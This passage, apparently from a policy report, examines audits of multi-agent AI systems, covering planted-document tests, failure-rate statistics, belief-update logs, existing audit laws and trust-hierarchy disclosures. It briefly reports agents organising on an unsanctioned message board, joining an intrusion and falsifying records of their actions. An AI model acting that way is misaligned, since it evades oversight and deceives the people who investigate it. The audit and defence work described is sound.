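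To measure how far the false claim spreads, the auditor counts the runs in which it reaches each stage. Suppose that in 100 runs the document-reading agent passes on the claim 70 times, the decision agent treats it as fact 40 times, and the office refuses the applicant 25 times. If the office refuses the same applicant in 3 of 100 runs without the document, the document accounts for about 22 of the 25 refusals. The counts also show where to make repairs. In this example, the document-reading agent usually passes on the false claim, but later stages sometimes stop it. The auditor should then submit a new application from the same address to see whether the second adult is still in memory.

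The office must also be able to withdraw trust from the contractor. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) presents a reference design for systems of agents in which every signed object carries an epoch, a number that rises whenever the operator changes a key or a policy. The software that enforces permissions rejects any object with an epoch below the accepted minimum. An auditor can test this by raising the minimum, resending an old message from the contractor and checking that the software rejects it. A household claim accepted earlier may still be in the case file, so the auditor also has to check whether the office can find and correct every decision that relied on it.

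A named person signs the audit opinion at the end. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* requires that person to have the authority to withhold it, and does not allow an AI system to issue it.

### What zero failures in 100 runs shows

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so one clean run means little. Suppose the auditor plants a false document in 100 runs and the office never wrongly refuses a claim. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^100:

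| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

A system that fails once in every hundred cases would therefore pass this 100-case test more than a third of the time. By convention, statisticians rule out failure rates that would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^100 = 0.05 gives p = 2.95%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%. If 2,000 real claims a year contained a document like this, a perfect test result would still be compatible with up to 59 wrongful refusals a year.

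To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, the auditor needs 299 runs without a failure. A claim of "below 0.1%" needs 2,995. If one run fails, the 1% claim requires 473 runs. Li and colleagues report no failures in 240 attacks, with a 95% interval that runs up to 1.58%. This is somewhat more cautious than the 1.24% from the calculation above.

The calculation also assumes that the runs resemble the cases the office will meet. Testing one tenancy agreement 299 times supports a claim about that agreement only. An attacker will look for the document that works best, so the auditor should vary the wording, the type of document and the point at which it enters the system. Even then, the result does not cover attacks the auditor did not think of.

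### Auditable belief updates

Much of the audit would be easier if agent systems recorded changes in belief as they happened. Li and colleagues propose such a record, which would store each belief's strength, its uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of its source and its vulnerability to manipulation.

An incoming message cannot change this record directly. A language model first extracts the claim and its evidence and proposes an update. The surrounding software then checks the sender, signatures, timestamps and other details, and traces the sources to any common origin. If three agents repeat a claim from one database, the software treats their evidence as dependent. It then accepts the update, reduces it, holds it for verification or rejects it, and logs the decision with the evidence.

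The software limits how much one message can change the strength of a belief. The largest permitted change is B = η × Q × (1 − u) × (1 − r), where Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the existing uncertainty about the claim, r is the risk that pressure (such as urgency or repetition) is driving the update, and η (eta) sets the overall scale. If η is 1, Q is 0.5, u is 0.4 and r is 0.1, the limit is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the software would cut a proposed increase of 0.8 to 0.27.

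In the housing case, an auditor could look up the belief about the second adult and find the contractor's message, the address record behind it and the record's date. If the date were missing, the software would hold the claim for verification before making any lasting, high-impact update. But an old record might still pass if it were correctly dated and came from a usually reliable contractor, unless the office had set a limit on the age of address data. The proposal would therefore help the auditor explain the refusal more than it would help the applicant avoid it.

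Li and colleagues tested a prototype on attacks that built up over four rounds, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Without protection, the agent accepted unsafe updates in 74 of 240 cases. A list of verified sources reduced this to 24, and the full system reduced it to zero without blocking any of the 219 legitimate updates that the agent had approved. When the researchers removed the checks for shared sources and for accumulated small changes, the agent again accepted unsafe updates in 74 cases.

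This is encouraging, but the attacks used shared sources, repetition and gradual drift, the patterns those two checks are meant to detect. The researchers had also matched the attacks to the legitimate cases on number of sources, strength of evidence and declared reliability, so the reduced system had little information left for telling them apart. In a separate test of 400 attacks on an agent's tools and memory, a plain list of trusted tools blocked every attack, as did the full system.

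The prototype also had to trade safety against usefulness. In a test with 1,013 deceptive requests that combined text and images, a strict setting let an unsafe response through in 1.78% of cases but blocked 18.74% of harmless requests. At that setting, a benefits office might hold up nearly a fifth of honest claims. A looser setting blocked 2.96% of harmless requests but let an unsafe response through in 6.71% of the deceptive cases.

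The language model that writes the proposed updates may misread a message or miss a claim. Text in the decision agent's context window could also influence it without ever being recorded as a belief. An auditor therefore still has to run the test with the planted document, even if the record shows no problems. The record also raises privacy problems. Li and colleagues warn that such a system could infer how easily a user's own beliefs can be changed.

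### One defence with opposite results

Aydin's case for cognitive testing before deployment relies on two experiments. They support the CIA+TA framework, which adds trust and autonomy to the three traditional aims of information security (confidentiality, integrity and availability).

In *Think First, Verify Always*, Aydin (2025) gave 76 people a three-minute lesson on thinking independently and checking important AI output, and gave 75 others a lesson on ordinary matters such as backups and passwords. On the test that followed, the first group scored 65.3% and the second 57.4%. The lesson might be useful for training the case officers who review the decision agent's work, but the trial provides no evidence about agents because it tested only people.

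The other experiment tested language models, with prompts based on the same advice. Aydin (2025), in *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence*, ran between 630 and 3,150 trials for each of seven weaknesses. The introduction to the CIA+TA paper gives this range as the number of trials per model, but the original breakdown shows that each total covers all seven models together. For some weaknesses, each model therefore had only 30 runs with the defence in place. The results for two of the models were as follows:

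| Weakness | Effect of the defence on Kimi | Effect of the defence on Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional framing | 96% lower | 70% higher |
| False claims in the context | 38% higher | 135% higher |
| Adopting a false role | 100% lower | 96% lower |
| Conflicting goals, feedback task | 271% higher | 14% lower |

The 96% reduction and the 135% increase concern different weaknesses, so the fair comparison is in the first row, where a defence against emotional framing helped Kimi and harmed Mistral. For that weakness, the study measured changes in how often emotional words appeared, so a 96% reduction does not mean 96% fewer bad decisions. Kimi had the best result for emotional framing, but on the feedback task it also had the largest increase in the study, which was more than 135%.

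For a benefits office, the row on false claims matters most. In six of the seven models, telling agents to verify what they read increased the adoption of false claims, yet a checklist might ask for this kind of instruction and most auditors would accept it as a safeguard. In Mistral, the rate rose from 30.3% to 71.2%. (The paper elsewhere gives 40% and 88% for what appears to be the same result, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.) Aydin suggests that the instruction backfires because the models have no outside source to check against. The decision agent also had no outside source for checking the address data.

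The auditor has to test the office's own agents with and without each defence, because a checklist can only record that the defence exists. The defence against adopting a false role cut the problem by at least 90% in all seven models, so some defences may transfer well. But the study tried only one wording of the prompt for each weakness and tested no systems of agents, so its figures cannot predict how the benefits office's agents would behave.

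It is also hard to choose a pass mark. Aydin proposes that developers stop a release if the defence against false claims or emotional framing reduces the problem by less than 20%. All seven models would have failed on false claims. The CIA+TA paper offers a graded scale instead, on which a remaining risk below 5 out of 10 allows standard deployment and a risk above 9 requires further protection. Aydin describes these thresholds as illustrations only. The scale is also flawed because it always gives the least exploitable of the seven weaknesses a risk of 0 and the most exploitable a risk of 10. Adopting a false role scored 0 even before any defence, although the attack's median success rate was about 22%. Such a score can help an office decide what to repair first, but it can't help a regulator decide whether the office is safe.

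### Should such audits be compulsory?

A legislator who wanted to require these audits for high-risk systems would have to defend four claims: tests of single agents miss failures of trust, deployers' own checks miss them too, an outside auditor can find them reliably, and the benefits exceed the costs.

There is good evidence that testing each agent alone can miss problems. In the housing case every agent could pass its own test, and in the Hugging Face intrusion the false belief spread through a message board that no test of an isolated agent would have included. The office could test the decision agent alone by sending it fake messages from the contractor, which would work for known problems and cost less than a full audit. But the tester would first have to know that unrequested household claims were a danger, and that knowledge comes from examining how the agents work together.

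Deployers may be able to do the work themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that they can draw on established controls such as restricted access, monitoring for unusual behaviour and audit logs. In-house engineers could also plant false documents in a test copy, and they know the system better than an outside auditor would. The case for an outside auditor is stronger when a chain crosses organisations. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources expects agents increasingly to deal with the agents of suppliers, customers and unknown parties. However, an auditor hired by the benefits office has no more right than the office to see the contractor's address data, so the law or the contract must grant access. An independent auditor also has less reason to overlook a fault that would delay the launch, though this benefit shrinks if the office chooses and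 pays the auditor.

The case for these audits is weakest on whether auditors can find these failures reliably. The auditing method that Laws and colleagues tested was good at catching dishonest agents, but the contractor's agent was honest and wrong. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* leaves metrics and tools for observing and auditing agents' beliefs and goals to future work. A convincing trial would plant faults in a system, have several audit teams examine it, and compare their findings. Without such evidence, a compulsory audit could certify an unsafe office and make its staff less careful.

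The reliability of an audit depends partly on how far an agent's stated reasoning can be trusted. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* proposes requiring agents in aerospace and defence to log their reasoning steps in a store that nobody can alter, like a flight recorder, so that investigators can audit "intent rather than just action". But such a store would preserve misleading explanations as well as accurate ones. Li and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether a model holds a claim as true, repeats it or invents it. In the Hugging Face case, recorded reasoning helped investigators understand why agents joined the attack, but some agents had falsified the records of their actions.

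Stated reasoning is therefore worth keeping, but an auditor should treat it as a lead to check. Suppose the decision agent logs the applicant's wage as the reason for the refusal. The auditor can rerun the claim many times without the contractor's remark about the second adult. If the refusals mostly disappear, the remark was decisive and the logged reason was wrong. This test doesn't depend on the agent's honesty or insight, but it does require a faithful test copy.

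It is not yet clear whether the benefits of an audit would outweigh its costs. To show a failure rate below 1% for each of ten kinds of false document, and to match every run with one that leaves the document out, the auditor would need at least 299 × 10 × 2 = 5,980 runs. The computing may be cheap, but staff would have to prepare the cases, build the test copy and persuade the contractor to cooperate. They might have to repeat the work whenever the office changed its model, because Aydin's results varied so much between models. The benefit depends on how often trust between agents fails in ordinary use, but the best-documented incidents of 2026 happened during evaluations.

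Audits also have cheaper alternatives. The strict permissions in *Bounded Agents* would limit the damage a manipulated agent could do, but would not have prevented the housing refusal. The guidance on the Australian Cyber Security Centre's website would keep agents out of sensitive work altogether. That would protect claimants better than an unproven audit, though the office would lose whatever speed the agents bring. If a public office still uses agents for such decisions, requiring it to keep detailed records and give auditors access to the whole chain is easier to justify at present than requiring it to pass an audit. Investigators would need those records after a failure in any case, and researchers could use them to find out whether the audits work.

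## How such audits compare with existing audits of AI and security

A public office that wants outsiders to check its agents in late 2026 can already buy several kinds of audit, and Illinois and California have passed laws about AI auditors. Nobody designed these schemes for agents that accept claims from one another, though some are more relevant than others. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, and the results are a reason for caution in drafting a similar law for agents.

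### The schemes that exist

SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 are voluntary, although business customers often insist on them. SOC 2 is a report on a service company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company may add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it deals with suppliers. An organisation can have a sound management process and still run an agent that makes bad decisions.

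The EU's conformity assessment will be compulsory for high-risk systems once the postponed duties apply, and it concerns the system itself. The provider must show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. Article 43 lets providers carry out the assessment themselves for most of the uses listed in Annex III, including public benefits, so the benefits office's agents could lawfully go into service without any independent examination. Outside "notified bodies" assess some biometric systems and many regulated products.

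Illinois requires some AI developers to undergo an annual independent audit under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies this audit as the law's main advance on those of California and New York. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start a year later. In the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signature, the audit duty applies to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor reports on compliance with the section of the law that governs these frameworks. The law firm Cooley (2026) compares the duty to audits under the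 EU's Digital Services Act and sees a shift from documenting risk management to proving that it works.

California has regulated AI auditors without requiring audits. A law that the governor approved on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It explicitly does not require anyone to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. A companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that AI systems need to comply with state law. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, considers the two laws a first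 step towards audit requirements.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, also provides for an external auditor. The Associated Press and NDTV Profit reported that month that the accord covers internal controls and a board committee as well, but that it is voluntary and has no legal force.

| Scheme | What the auditor examines | Who audits | Access | How often | After a failure |
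|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A service company's controls over security and any areas it adds | Licensed accounting firm | Records, staff and samples of controls at work | Usually yearly | Critical opinion; customers decide what to do |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Certification body | Documents, staff and samples of practice | Yearly checks; renewal every three years | Corrections or loss of certificate |
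| EU conformity assessment | A high-risk system's compliance with the AI Act | The provider, for most Annex III uses | Full access to its own system | Before use and after a substantial modification | No lawful sale or use; possible fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | A large developer's compliance with its framework duties | Independent third party | All materials reasonably necessary, under security restrictions | Yearly from 2028 | Published findings; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
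| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Mainly controls needed to comply with state law | Registered auditor, with or without state designation | By agreement | No set schedule | No automatic penalty for the company |
| White House accord | Internal controls | Outside auditor | No enforceable right | No enforceable schedule | No legal penalty |

A bad audit report in Illinois does not stop a developer from releasing a model. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, but a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered. Publishing the findings may matter more. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

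### Which schemes would reach trust between agents

In the housing case, the contractor sells a service, so it is the most likely party to have a SOC 2 report. A report on security alone could confirm that the contractor protects its servers well without mentioning that its address data was two years old. If the contractor had added processing integrity, the auditor would also have checked whether its processing was complete, valid and accurate. But SOC 2 allows a company to "carve out" its suppliers, and the auditor then examines how the company monitors a supplier, not the supplier's controls. If the contractor bought its addresses from a data broker, the error could fall outside the report's scope.

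An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could ask how the office decides which outside data to rely on, which might expose the missing rule for unrequested claims. But the auditor would be checking whether a procedure existed, and would not normally plant a false document to see what the agents did with it.

The AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors in the system or its environment, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. The contractor's remark about a second adult fits that description well. But the provider judges its own resilience, and one that never thought of unrequested claims as a danger is unlikely to test for them.

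Illinois also provides for an outside auditor, but its law concerns catastrophic risk, which the engrossed text defines as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A wrongly refused housing claim is far below that threshold. The law is more relevant to events like the Hugging Face intrusion, because a developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight. An auditor could reasonably ask whether the developer had considered agents organising themselves on a message board. But the law leaves much of the framework's content to the developer, so a framework that barely mentioned communication between agents might still pass.

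California's designated auditors could choose to specialise in delegation. The designation criteria refer to systems or models "in operation", and auditing a system in operation suits agents better than testing a model alone. Companies do not have to request such an audit, however. The benefits office is therefore outside the scheme with the strongest auditor, and no independent auditor is provided under the scheme whose subject suits it best.

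### How much assurance an audit of delegation needs

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a scale for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They are particularly concerned about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a system or company and draws a conclusion about the whole. One such error is to assume that a system is safe because its components are safe. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm when software links it to tools and other agents. The office's five agents, each able to pass its own test, are an example.

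The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. At AAL-1, an auditor spends a few weeks, or at most a few months, testing one system from outside and reading a limited amount of internal material. The auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. This kind of audit can find obvious failures but not gaps between what the documents describe and what staff do.

An AAL-2 audit takes months. The auditor reads samples of logs, decision records and information about past incidents, interviews staff in several departments and repeats some of the company's own tests. The auditor also confirms that the system under test is the one in use. Such an audit can reveal sloppy practice and selective reporting of good results, but the auditor still has to assume that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

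At AAL-3, auditors work with the company for years, monitor its systems continuously and may examine anything they consider relevant. Someone other than the company pays them. AAL-4 is meant to work even if the company tries hard to cheat. It involves tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

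An audit of delegation in the benefits office would need at least AAL-2. At AAL-1, the auditor could submit false documents and count wrongful refusals, but would have to rely on the office's account of which agents exchange messages and what they remember. AAL-2 provides the logs, incident records and check on the deployed system that the auditor needs to trace a claim back to the contractor. The scale describes audits of a single company, but two organisations run the office's agents, so the auditor would need AAL-2 access to both. A lower level at the contractor would limit any conclusion about household claims.

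A developer running thousands of agents is a harder case, mainly because of timing. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used the unsanctioned message board. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents (an assumed figure, since the investigators report only "tens of thousands"), 4% of them would have used the board. An auditor who read 50 transcripts at random would have had a 1 − 0.96^50 = 87% chance of reading at least one from an agent that used it. Sampling can work well if the records are accurate and the auditor looks at the right time. But a hierarchy formed on that board within a day, and a yearly audit could easily come months too late. Continuous monitoring, which becomes extensive only at AAL-3, would matter more here than deeper access to the models.

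Cost may be the deciding factor for many deployers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an audit would cost $300,000–$600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2 and several million a year above that. An office that handled 20,000 claims a year would pay about $50 per claim for a $1 million audit. The estimates are for leading AI developers. Five agents with narrow tasks should cost less to examine, but the contractor's part of the work would add to the cost.

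### Sixteen security frameworks and 193 threats

An auditor also needs a list of things to look for. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026) measures how well existing security frameworks supply one. The study responds to a request for information from the US standards agency NIST.

The team compiled a detailed technical description of multiagent systems, then prompted a generative AI model to find threats in each part of it and explain why each threat differed from those already known for single AI systems. A specialist reviewed the resulting list of about 1,700 candidates, and the team organised them into 193 main threats in nine categories, including trust exploitation, memory poisoning, and identity and provenance. The team then scored 16 frameworks against every threat on a three-point scale, and treated an average of 2 as the minimum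 a framework should reach.

The Agentic Security Initiative of OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. Across all the frameworks, the least-covered categories were non-determinism and data leakage, with average scores of 1.231 and 1.340. Five threats were not covered by any framework.

Nguyen and colleagues report that OWASP's framework had the "best coverage", at 65.3%, but also that no framework achieved "majority coverage" of any category. These findings can't both be right if 65.3% is the share of all threats that OWASP's framework covers. They fit together better if the percentage is an average score out of three, because the average would then be 0.653 × 3 = 1.96, just short of the minimum of 2. It may also overstate coverage. If the scale starts at 1, as the scores suggest, a framework that covered no threats would get 33%, and OWASP's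 result would be only 48% of the way from no coverage to full coverage.

An AI model proposed the list of threats, one person carried out the initial review, and the method gives equal weight to a hijacked keyboard shortcut and a corrupted chain of delegation. Despite these limits, some entries closely resemble the housing case. In one, an agent extracts the wrong customer identifier and the next agent assumes it is valid, so the error grows along the chain. In another, a five-agent workflow turns a single decision into five approval requests, and the human reviewer starts approving them without looking. The low score for non-determinism suggests that current frameworks give auditors little help with systems that answer the same question differently each time. An auditor who followed the best of these frameworks would still have to design the repeated tests with planted documents.

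### What happened when New York City made an AI audit compulsory

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or screens job candidates. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other discrimination laws still apply.

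In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the audit reports and applicant notices required by New York City's Local Law 144. They found reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so a job applicant can't tell whether an employer with no report is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

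For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who worked under the law and traced many of its problems to vague definitions. The law was unclear about which tools it covered and who counted as an independent auditor, so employers, software vendors and auditors largely settled these questions themselves.

Enforcement was also weak. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, found that the responsible city department had received two complaints about hiring tools in two years. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential instances at the same companies. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters never reached the department.

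A system that relies on complaints is poorly suited to this kind of harm, because a rejected candidate rarely knows that software was involved. Similarly, the woman refused housing support would know the outcome, but not that one agent had treated another's remark as true.

Illinois has avoided some of these faults. The fine for a first violation there is up to $1 million, compared with at most $500 in New York. Few companies meet the Illinois thresholds for revenue and computing power, and under the engrossed text the state publishes a list of large developers that have filed the required disclosure statement, so a missing audit should be easy to notice. But a law requiring audits from everyone who deploys agents in high-risk work would, like New York's, cover a very large number of organisations. Article 6 of the AI Act also leaves an opening similar to the one in New York, because it lets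 providers conclude that a listed system does not materially influence decisions and so is not high-risk, though they must document their reasons. A workable audit duty would need a public register of the systems it covers and a regulator that checks some of those who claim to be exempt.

### Standards, auditors and pay

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI are detailed enough to use. Audits of trust between agents lack even a customary pass mark. Writing detailed standards too early could also do harm, because companies tend to optimise for whatever an auditor measures, and a standard that takes years to revise will fall behind systems that change within months. The paper proposes fixing the goals of an audit and letting the methods develop, under a non-profit body that would inspect the auditors and set standards subject to government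 approval. This body would be modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, which was created after the Enron accounting scandal.

According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a state commission to write both minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems. The enacted law instead has an agency set criteria for the auditors, with advice from working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A sensible first standard for delegation would require auditors to report how many runs they made, which false claims they planted, which models the agents used and which suppliers refused access. Regulators could compare these reports and set a pass mark once they had evidence for one.

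Qualified auditors are scarce. Auditing agents requires expertise in AI, security and auditing, and many of the people who know the most about frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly but allow recent employees to do narrow technical work as subcontractors. They also suggest training academic researchers. AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its requirements, which should increase the number of auditors, although an accountancy licence doesn't prove skill with language models. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites an official estimate that running an earlier version of the registration scheme would cost $5–10 million a year.

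Qualified auditors may also avoid the most dangerous systems, because auditors are usually much smaller than the companies they examine and a lawsuit over a critical report could ruin them. Legal protection for auditors who act in good faith would help, but if it is too broad, the victims of a careless audit may have nobody to sue.

Auditors also depend on the companies that pay them. Illinois and California both forbid payment that depends on the audit's result, and Illinois also forbids the auditor and the company from holding a financial interest in each other. Auditors still have a reason to please a client who may hire someone else next year. Financial auditors often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to independence, but there are so few large frontier AI developers that specialist auditors would struggle to stay below that share. California also dropped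 a useful safeguard from AB 1405. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version bars them only while they are taking part in it.

Brundage and colleagues want progress by the end of 2026 on payment models that remove this dependence. The problem is easier to solve for public bodies, because most governments already have an institution that audits public spending. That institution could choose the auditor for a benefits office and pay the fee from a central budget. Private deployers could contribute to a common fund from which a regulator appoints auditors, though this would add some bureaucracy and reduce choice.

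### Other companies' agents, and systems that change

Illinois gives auditors a right of access to the materials they reasonably need to check the developer. That right would be of little help in auditing the benefits office's contractor or the contractor's data broker. The AI Act partly addresses this gap. Article 25 requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. An office could demand the same access for its auditor before signing a contract, when it has the most bargaining power.

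Suppliers have legitimate reasons to be careful, since their records may contain trade secrets or other clients' personal data. Illinois lets developers restrict note-taking and require auditors to work on site, and similar rules could protect suppliers. Technical methods may eventually allow an auditor to run tests without seeing the supplier's model or revealing the test questions. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial of this kind by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but it used only small systems that were not in production.

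If a supplier still refuses, the auditor can draw a conclusion from the refusal. Financial auditors already qualify their opinion when a company withholds evidence, and Brundage and colleagues would have AI auditors assume the worst when a company has no good reason to refuse. At the benefits office, the auditor would report that nobody had verified the contractor's household data, and the office could then stop its agent from using those data to refuse claims. That would have protected the housing applicant without access to the contractor's servers.

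Even a thorough audit can go out of date within days or weeks, so a yearly schedule, as in Illinois, leaves long gaps. The EU requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", and a contractor's switch to another model might not obviously count as one. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that list the conditions they depend on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that lapse or drop to a lower level when those conditions change. They concede that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review.

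For delegation, the office could avoid much of that argument by testing after every change. Once an auditor has prepared a set of planted documents, software can retest the agents with them overnight whenever an agent's model or permissions change, and call the auditor back if wrongful refusals increase. The auditor would have to keep the documents secret and regularly replace some of them, so that nobody could tune the agents to pass. The office must also know when a change happens. If a contractor replaced its model without notice, the old certificate would still look valid, so the contract should require notice before any such change.

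## What a trust-hierarchy disclosure would contain

Before an auditor can test the benefits office's agents, someone has to work out which agents rely on which others. A trust-hierarchy disclosure would require the office to record this itself, keep the record current and show it to outsiders. No law yet requires such a document. The nearest duty is in Annex IV of the AI Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to document how that system interacts with other AI systems that are not part of it. That documentation is for the authorities, not the public, and the duty starts in December 2027 for systems like the office's.

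### A record for the benefits office

An office can't list everything its agents believe about one another, which is what the *Cognitive Integrity Framework* means by "trust hierarchies". For each link, though, it can list who gives the task, which permission goes with it, and what the giver may accept as true when the answer comes back. Suppose the office rewrites its rules after the housing error. Its record might begin like this:

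| Who gives the task | Who receives it | Task | Permission passed on | What the giver may accept in reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent (office) | Document-reading agent (office) | Extract facts from a claim's documents | Read those documents | Wage, rent and household members, each with a page reference |
| Decision agent (office) | Verification agent (contractor) | Confirm the applicant's wage | See name, address and stated wage for one hour | "Confirmed", "not confirmed" or a different wage |
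| Decision agent (office) | Payment agent (office) | Pay a granted claim | Make one payment, up to the amount granted | Confirmation of payment |
| Decision agent (office) | Case officer (person) | Review an unusual case or a planned refusal | Read the whole case file | Any decision, including one that overrules the agent |

No chain in the system may have more than two delegations, counted from the decision agent, so the contractor's agent may pass the wage check to only one more agent, which the contractor must name. A case officer must approve every refusal and every payment above a set amount. The head of casework can cancel the contractor's credential at any time, and the office then reopens each decision from the past 30 days that relied on the contractor's replies. The record also includes a version number, a date and the name of the model behind each agent.

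The last column matters most, and ordinary access records don't have it. Before the error, an accurate entry for the contractor would have been "anything its agent writes", which would have given whoever filled in the form a reason to ask why.

The case officer has a row because agents can also delegate to people. *Intelligent AI Delegation* covers this and borrows the term "span of control", the number of subordinates one manager can effectively oversee. Suppose the office decides 20,000 claims a year and refuses 30% of them. That makes 6,000 refusals to approve, or about 27 on each of 220 working days. At 15 minutes each, they would take one person nearly seven hours a day, which is a full-time job. An officer with only an hour to spare could give each refusal about two minutes. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, warns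 that frequent checkpoints can turn into routine approvals when there are more than people can carefully review. The record should therefore include the number of approvals per officer, because "a person approves every refusal" would be true whether each refusal got 15 minutes or two.

### What each reader would receive

A regulator needs the full record, its earlier versions and the right to check it against the logs. The regulator can also compare records from many offices. If forty offices bought checks from the same contractor, only the regulator could see that one stale database was affecting them all.

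The contractor needs much less information. It should see the row for its own agent, what the office does with the replies and how the office can withdraw its trust, but it does not need the payment limits. In return, it would have to name any other agents it uses and say how old its data is. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, an open standard that lets agents from different organisations find one another and exchange tasks, already has a mechanism that could support this tiered access. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) reports that an agent publishes a card about itself and that other agents may retrieve an extended card after authentication.

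The applicant needs an account of her own case. A useful letter would explain that an AI agent refused the claim because a contractor's system reported a second adult with an income at her address, that the office had asked the contractor only about her wage, and that a case officer can correct the mistake. Mateescu argues for about this level of detail in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, saying that people should be able to identify what a system did, under which authority and by what logic, without having to understand its technical architecture.

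However, Mateescu is writing about users who hand tasks to an agent and can take them back. The applicant delegated nothing that she could revoke, so her protection depends on being able to contest the result. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by many high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role, but that right doesn't expressly extend to the chain of agents behind the decision.

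A one-page disclosure might be enough for the public. It could state which stages use AI agents, whether an outside company supplies some of the facts, whether a person approves each refusal, and how often the office reverses refusals on appeal. An advice charity that noticed a jump in reversals could then ask the regulator to look at the full record.

### What other documents already reveal

Developers already publish system cards, which describe how they have built a model into an application and the risks and safeguards of a given use. The World Economic Forum finds such documents essential for technical understanding, but finds that they do not record how much authority an organisation has granted for a specific use. The developer's card for the decision agent might be the same whether the office let the agent refuse claims or only sort them.

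A software bill of materials lists a program's components and their suppliers, so that an organisation can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. The office's list might include the code library that connects to the contractor. It would not normally include the contractor's agent, which runs elsewhere as a service, or show what the decision agent does with that agent's replies.

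Agent identifiers solve a different problem, which is verifying who an agent is and what it is authorised to do. The World Economic Forum mentions two proposals, the Agent Name Service and Model Context Protocol - Identity, for giving agents persistent identities along with information about delegation. It also suggests that cross-border uses may need an "agent passport", a portable credential with verifiable claims about an agent's identity, authorisation and compliance with local rules. None of these would have prevented the housing error, because the sender's identity and permissions were never in doubt.

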